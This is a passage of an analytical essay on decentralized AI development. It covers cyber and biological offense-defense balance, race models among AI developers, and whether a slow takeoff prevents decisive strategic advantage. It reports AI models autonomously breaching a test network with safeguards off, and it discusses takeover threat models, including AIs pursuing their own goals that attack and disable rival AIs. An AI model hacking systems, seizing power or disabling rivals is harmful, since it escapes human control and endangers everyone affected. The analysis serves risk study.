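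The critics' argument is stronger when each threat needs its own countermeasure. Two engineered pandemics at once might require two vaccines, and the same laboratories and factories would have to make both. Adding layers of defense also doesn't help if none of them works against the weapon.

Even if the objection is right, a monopoly wouldn't necessarily do better. Toner's case against permanent restriction would still apply, and everyone would have to trust the monopolist with that power.

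### Who can be deterred?

Defenders don't need to block every attack if they can make attacking a bad bet. Suppose an attacker gains *G* by getting away with it and loses *F* if caught, and *p* is the chance of being caught. The attack is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*

If the loss is ten times the gain, a greater than 9% chance of being caught is enough to deter someone who thinks this way.

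Large attacks also give defenders more chances to detect them. A single mistake at any step may expose the intruder, a problem security specialists call the intruder's dilemma. If each step carries a 5% risk of discovery, the chance of being discovered is 23% for a five-step operation and 64% for a 20-step one. Plots that need many people also risk somebody talking.

These are good replies when the attacker is a company, a criminal who wants money, or a government that wants to survive. But among governments, better defenses can sometimes make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, and worst when offense has a moderate one, because then they pay for large armies and still sometimes fight big wars. When offense has a very large advantage, wars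 are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. If the states start there, a partial improvement in defense could leave them worse off. The finding about shorter, smaller wars wouldn't carry over to engineered pandemics, which can be enormous because offense is so strong.

The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind being caught or killed. Detecting their attacks still helps, but only if the detection comes in time. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and failed, largely because its members lacked the skill. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The police already suspected the cult and had planned to raid it two days later. Capable AI might supply some of the skill that groups like this lack.

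That leaves defenses that work regardless of what the attacker wants or how good its AI is. A mask filters a virus equally well whether a novice or a superintelligence designed the virus. The same goes for ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air, and for software mathematically proven to lack a certain kind of flaw. Attackers can't intimidate or outsmart these defenses, but they can still look for a route that the defenses don't cover.

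### Cyber: a hardened network falls

Attackers' tools improved very quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed an attack on Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI had built (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI didn't plant a way in. The network's design had also been through a security review (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

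Both models broke in without human help on every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

A real attack would be harder. The models' safeguards against hacking were off, and a setup error gave them a head start that may have spared them some work. No security team was watching the network, either. In the layered model above, an attacker wins every race if nobody is looking for it, so we can't tell from the test how often the models would have got through before somebody noticed. The test does show that the models could find ways into a carefully designed network.

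The low price could also help defenders. A company with access to the same model could attack its own network first and fix the weaknesses it found, if it had the staff to do so.

AI models still fail to break some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

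Outside the laboratory, defenders moved first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

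Attackers then started to catch up. In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers used widely available hacking software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This is roughly what we would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model: big software makers fix flaws by the hundred, while attackers target organizations that have neglected the basics.

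Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks the imbalance will last for a while because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can use an AI agent to attack a hospital's network without caring what it breaks, but the hospital can't be that careless with its own network, even to protect it.

### Cyber: proofs for 123 libraries

Finding flaws one at a time is a slow way to reach the bottom row of the table, where the attacker has no flaws left to exploit. Formal verification offers a shortcut. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a property, such as never crashing with a memory error, and a computer checks every step. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

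Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic argues that such proofs are necessary because AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that standard defenses are no longer enough. Anthropic sells the AI that writes the proofs, but once a computer has checked a proof, no one has to trust Anthropic to accept it.

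A proof covers only what it states. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes writing down what the software should do and which assumptions are safe. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for expertise. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the method, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

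Proofs about code also do little to stop attackers who use stolen passwords. Martin reports that when AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Attackers have the advantage for now. They can already use the new models against a whole network, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software such networks run. But proofs hold until someone changes the code, and they can be copied for free, so defenders' position should improve as proofs accumulate.

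### Biology: harder to patch

Defenders start from a weaker position in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. This is only one study, but the finding is plausible. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a defender with an excellent AI for predicting proteins may still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Having better AI than the attacker might not be enough, and defenders would lose even that advantage if attackers got equally good AI at the same time.

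AI companies took the danger seriously in 2025. OpenAI warned about novices, and in May Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to make such weapons. These precautions don't show how much likelier a novice with AI is to succeed. Biological attackers also need laboratory skills, equipment and materials, which gives defenders chances to stop them that they don't have against hackers. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders.

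Whether defenders could cover every threat depends on the type of defense. Vaccines and drugs mostly work against particular pathogens, and there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one. In that respect they resemble missile defense. But diseases travel by only a few routes, such as air, water, food, touch and insects. Defenses that block a route work even against a pathogen nobody has seen before.

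Far-ultraviolet light is a promising defense against pandemics. At around 222 nanometers, it kills germs in the air but barely penetrates skin, so lamps could run while people are in the room. Researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure and of the ozone the lamps produce. Stockpiles of reusable masks could also keep power stations, water plants and hospitals staffed through a pandemic.

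These defenses don't have to be perfect, while cyber defenses often do because a hacker may need only one missed flaw. As in Buterin's estimate for airborne disease, the effects of partial measures multiply, and an outbreak shrinks once the average case infects fewer than one other person.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders cover every line of attack? | Possibly, one piece of software at a time | Not pathogen by pathogen, but perhaps route by route |
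| What do attackers need besides AI? | Computers and internet access | Laboratory skills, equipment and materials |
| What does it cost to extend a defense? | Copying is nearly free, but installing it takes work | Each building needs its own lamps or filters |
| Do defenders need AI as good as the attacker's? | Yes for finding flaws first, no for proven code | Perhaps for designing vaccines, no for cleaning air |

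The single-weapon objection is therefore strongest in biology. Clean air wouldn't protect against an attack through food or on crops, and it would do little about mirror bacteria spreading through soil. It would make the most obvious threat, an engineered airborne pandemic, much easier to survive, but only if the lamps, filters and masks were in place before the pathogen started spreading. Putting them in place doesn't require AI, but someone has to pay for them years in advance.

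## Does fast diffusion make developers race?

Fast diffusion probably makes developers race harder as long as the first to reach a capability keeps most of the reward. If followers get a large enough share, fast diffusion could make developers race less. Racing would also make the other preconditions harder to meet by reducing safety work and giving defenders less time.

### A race with one winner

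*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

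A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The paper calls *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than that:

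winner's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

A gap of 0.1 means the runner-up could draw level by giving up a tenth of full safety more than the leader does. The formula gives these results:

| Gap between the top two teams | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

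Fast diffusion narrows the gap between developers, which in this model makes disaster more likely. At enmity 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%. These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure the gap between real companies in units of safety. The model is also extreme in that two exactly equal teams take no precautions at all. Still, it is plausible that a developer with a small lead can't slow down much for safety without losing that lead.

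Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, raised a similar worry about sharing source code and scientific results. It could make competition so close that any developer who used a safety method that slowed development or reduced performance would lose. He was more positive about openness on safety methods.

### More teams and more information

Diffusion also lets more teams compete, and it shows them how well their rivals are doing, since they can test any open-weight model themselves. To study these effects, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability counts for more than skimping on safety. If every team knows every other team's capability and μ is no larger than *e*, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

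1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

When μ and *e* are both 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together. The next table shows how the results change with what the teams know, for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Whose capability a team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 82% |
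| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |

Development is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader skimps on safety if a rival is close.

These patterns have exceptions. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to gamble.

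### What if the runner-up can get lucky, or wait?

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in net performance (capability minus safety) and on how "decisive" the race is, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

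A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and over 99% when *m* is 50. If *m* is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so states stay careful. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck also changes the conclusion about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it is safer, because states that know they are far behind stop taking risks.

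They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the space race followed. These cases fit the model but don't test it.

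One extension of the model describes a decentralized world better than the basic version. In such a world, followers keep building AI after the leader has built it, so their mistakes can cause disasters too. When the loser's safety also counts, each side's own precautions protect it less, and both sides take fewer of them. The risk of disaster rises as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows.

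Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let the rivals wait. Two players learn more about a technology over time, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or hold off. A player that has learned more can reach the same performance with less risk. The effect of catching up depends on the laggard:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance, the laggard holds off until it catches up. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous.
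- If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance with what it already has, it gambles immediately. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can compete without taking such large risks.

This contradicts the rule that close races are the most dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a laggard gives up when overtaking isn't worthwhile, so the leader can be careful. In the later model, a frustrated laggard may try to win before the leader is ready, while two equals can both wait because each still has a fair chance of winning safely.

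Even so, Stafford and colleagues don't recommend closing gaps as a general policy. They warn that openness could enable laggards who were too weak to compete to join the race, which might raise the risk dramatically. They also suspect that evenly matched competitors would be less patient if there were more of them, since each would have a smaller chance of winning. Fast diffusion would strengthen weak competitors and bring in new ones.

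### Why easy catch-up might calm the race

The opposite argument is that fast diffusion gives developers less reason to race. Being first is valuable because others can't have the same thing soon afterward. If rivals can always catch up within weeks, a developer gains little by winning and loses little by coming second, so it can stop to fix a safety problem without fearing that the delay will ruin it. Its rivals know they can catch up too, so they have less reason to cut corners in response.

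The same reasoning undermines a common argument for countries to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If AI improves gradually, other countries can run their own projects and stay roughly level. The countries that gain most might then be those that use AI best throughout their economies, regardless of who built it first.

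*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a formal model in which three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They go too fast because each wants to win and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats the best human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

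Now suppose that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so there is no race to win. Each lab's discoveries also make its rivals' AI more dangerous at the same time as its own, so it can no longer ignore part of the danger. The labs slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario as assumptions, so the result about openness is more informative than the numbers. That result applies only to perfect openness. Gan notes that real releases arrive late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. When labs are on separate frontiers, adding more labs makes each one race harder, as in most of the older model's cases.

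Openness can also help by making restraint easier to enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm may hold back because it expects that speeding up would lead its rival to do the same. But if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually increased danger, partly because the teams choose only once and can't respond to each other.

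Visibility alone isn't enough, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, the equilibrium with constant racing disappears. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so two firms could be stuck in a race even though each would hold back if the other did.

### Who gets the prize?

The main disagreement is about how much of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. The formula Δ/*e* can represent both sides. Enmity, *e*, is what a team loses when a rival wins safely, and it falls if the team can soon share the benefits. Diffusion can therefore reduce both the gap, Δ, and *e*, and the winner's safety depends on which falls by more.

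Suppose the gap starts at 0.4 and enmity at 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Diffusion then halves the gap to 0.2.

| What happens to the cost of coming second | Enmity afterward | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.8 | 75% |
| It halves | 0.4 | 50% |
| It falls by three quarters | 0.2 | 0% |

Diffusion makes this race safer only if it reduces the harm of losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If even a brief lead brings a decisive strategic advantage, copies that arrive afterward help the losers little. The leader then has a rival close behind and just as much reason to win. If AI spreads more like electricity, coming second does a developer much less harm.

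Commercial AI looks like an intermediate case. A company with the best model has a few months to profit from it before it needs a better one to defend its position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a simple model of such a lead, in which diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If each side's own research moves at a constant speed, the lead settles at the difference between their speeds, divided by that fraction. Doubling the rate of diffusion therefore halves the lead. A leader that sees little value in the smaller lead may relax, but one that needs the old lead back has to double its advantage in speed.

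Open-weight models lag the leading models by roughly four to seven months. Being first is still profitable with that lag, but a leader who paused for half a year could lose most of its advantage. In Gan's model, diffusion eases race pressure only when the lag is close to zero, so at current speeds it probably adds to the pressure.

Automatic diffusion also takes away something a leader could offer in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A laggard that will get the discoveries anyway has no reason to agree.

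### How people and companies respond to close rivals

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified AI race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

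The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players. In their fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

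These patterns are suggestive at best because the researchers found them after the fact. The experiment also leaves out shared danger, since the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

The clearest real example is Anthropic, whose original safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

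Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet and that it was changing its commitments in anticipation.

Two promises in the current policy depend directly on rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

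- If Anthropic has such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their standards and delay if necessary.

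A single close follower with weak safeguards would release Anthropic from both promises. Fast diffusion makes such a follower more likely, and releasing open weights would weaken its safeguards further. The first promise also resembles the formula Δ/*e*, because Anthropic promises more caution when its lead is longer. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

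Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to competition, but also to tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. It didn't single out open-weight developers in the announcement.

OpenAI made a related change earlier, in April 2025, when it wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of its conditions was that it would first publicly disclose the adjustment. An open-weight release could trigger this clause, but the clause shows only what OpenAI was preparing for.

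Rivalry has also improved some safety practices. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters against bioweapons requests. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but the companies did publish the frameworks. This "race to the top" seems most likely for measures that take little time. In its current policy, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

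### One Western project or several?

An obvious way to reduce racing is to have fewer competing developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considers merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project.

Combining Western AI development into a single project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit could be modest. Governments can regulate several companies, and rivals have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research.

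The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling the West's chips in one project could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal the model's weights. If politicians had promoted the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however long the lead.

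A single Western project would mean less racing but far more concentrated power. It would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses, and less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work closely with the US government. Forethought warns that these conditions would make it easier for a small group to build AI with secret loyalties or to seize power. The government could write checks and balances into the project's design, but a powerful project might ignore them or get them changed, whereas competitors would be harder to get rid of.

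Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain. This is partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and think regulation can control the worst effects of racing. People who think misalignment is much more likely could reasonably prefer one project. The case for relying on regulation also looks weaker than it did in 2024, since Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had moved slowly.

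Forethought also suggests ways to keep several projects without letting one pull too far ahead. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. Rivals would then know that losing wouldn't leave them far behind, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But the leader would have less room to slow down, because its rivals would stay close.

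## Does a slow takeoff stop one actor from pulling ahead?

A slow takeoff makes it harder for one actor to pull far ahead, but doesn't rule it out. A leader that keeps enough of its progress to itself can still come to dominate over several years, so the decentralized strategy also needs fast diffusion. The same lead in time also gives a larger advantage when the frontier is moving faster.

### Why gradual progress should keep rivals close

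In an older picture of AI risk, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project builds an AI that improves itself very quickly and soon overpowers everyone. Many people find this unrealistic because big jumps in technology are rare and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. If AI improves gradually, ideas should spread through trade and theft, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. The leader would always have slightly weaker rivals that could unite against it.

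People who argue this way often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that description but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the 30-year lead that a conqueror needed shrinks to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads that long.

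One project could lead even if its rivals together discovered far more. Suppose each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the biggest private hoard has the most to work with. Leaks and spying could reduce that advantage, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

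Kokotajlo responded to the possibility of a coalition of rivals by saying that sharing AI research is harder than organizing a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a decisive advantage. That is true by his definition, but it matters a lot for decentralization whether the winner is one company or an alliance of thirty countries.

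### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo later retracted a key step in his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If research then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 300 ideas that the rival lacks to stay three years ahead.

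Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to every project hoarding everything. If instead only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90% are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

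A lead shrinks automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff could be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

He didn't abandon the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control through AI-assisted lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery".

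The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the leader's progress stays private. The speed of takeoff affects this only indirectly. For example, if AI research speeds up and spying doesn't, the leader can more easily keep its progress private.

### Lag and pace together

One reader of the retraction asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo said that it might. A simple formula connects the two ways of measuring a lead. If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is *L*/*d* doublings ahead:

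leader's advantage = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The table uses the measured open-weight lags of about 4 and 7 months, plus a 12-month lag, which is roughly the longest that still counts as fast diffusion. The 4.7-month doubling time is AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking.

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
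| 2.35 months | 3.3 | 7.9 | 34 |

Halving the doubling time squares the leader's advantage, so a world could pass the test for fast diffusion and still have a leader 34 times ahead of its followers.

These factors describe the length of the tasks a model can handle, and being able to do tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't make an actor 2.8 times as powerful. The practical difference could be small, or enormous if a task is just beyond the follower's ability, as AISI's hardened network was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

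A slower takeoff raises *d*, which by this formula should shrink the leader's advantage. But it can also lengthen *L*, depending on why progress is slow.

If research gets harder beyond a certain level of capability, the leader slows down first while the followers are still moving fast, so its advantage shrinks even if they remain the same number of months behind. With a 7-month lag, increasing the doubling time from 4.7 months to 12 reduces the leader's advantage from a factor of 2.8 to 1.5.

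If a chip shortage slows every developer at once, followers need longer to make the same progress. The 7-month lag grows to about 18 months, so diffusion no longer counts as fast. Society gets more time, but the leader is still 2.8 times ahead. A slow takeoff also gives leaders longer to use market power and regulation against their followers.

### The pace in late 2026

The best evidence on how fast a leading developer is moving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

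Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

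Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of it to help from AI, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

Doubling the pace puts the slow-takeoff condition at risk, because progress that would have taken four years takes two, less than the three the condition requires. It also widens the gap between leaders and followers. With a 7-month lag, the fall in AISI's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the leader's advantage from a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Halving the 4.7 months to account for METR's finding would be wrong, because it would probably count some of the same acceleration twice.

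The pace may not settle at double, either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to double overall progress. Some progress comes from training on more chips, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so her rough estimate is a tenfold speedup in labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

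According to Cotra, if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would be a fast takeoff. The extrapolation could fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI improves, or if there aren't enough chips for experiments.

METR's report also contains some evidence of hoarding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one jump in April 2026 and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. If those models do much of the research, Kokotajlo's wind gets weaker, because more of the leader's progress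 comes from tools its rivals don't have.

None of this proves that Anthropic is pulling away, because OpenAI and Google may be speeding up just as much internally. But a difference in speed would soon matter. If two developers started level and one doubled its capability every 4.7 months while the other took 9.4, the faster one would be 2.4 times as capable as the other after a year and nearly 6 times as capable after two.

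### When the attack comes before the defense

How long a lead does an actor need to defeat its rivals? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a model in which the competitors are AIs pursuing their own goals. The first AI to become powerful enough starts preparing an attack that would permanently disable the next one, which starts preparing a defense once it is powerful enough itself. The leader prevails if

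attack time < lag + defense time

In one of their examples, the second AI lags the leader by an average of 15 units of time (say, days), an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 3. On average, the second AI has its defense ready on day 18, which is 12 days before the attack. The standard deviations are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defense, so the standard deviation of the 12-day margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. For the attack to come first, the margin would have to fall more than 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a 0.3% chance of happening.

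The result depends heavily on the lag. If everything else stays the same, the leader's chance of winning is 50% with a lag of 27 days and 99.7% with a lag of 39 days. In another example, the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. With real lags of four to seven months, the second AI would be protected only if attacks took even longer to prepare.

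The speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome in the model. If each AI needs *T* days to become powerful enough, the first can attack on day *T* + attack time, and the second can defend on day *T* + lag + defense time. *T* cancels when the two dates are compared, so a takeoff of three years gives the leader the same chance as one of three weeks.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that *T* is the same for both AIs and doesn't affect the other three quantities. Both assumptions are doubtful:

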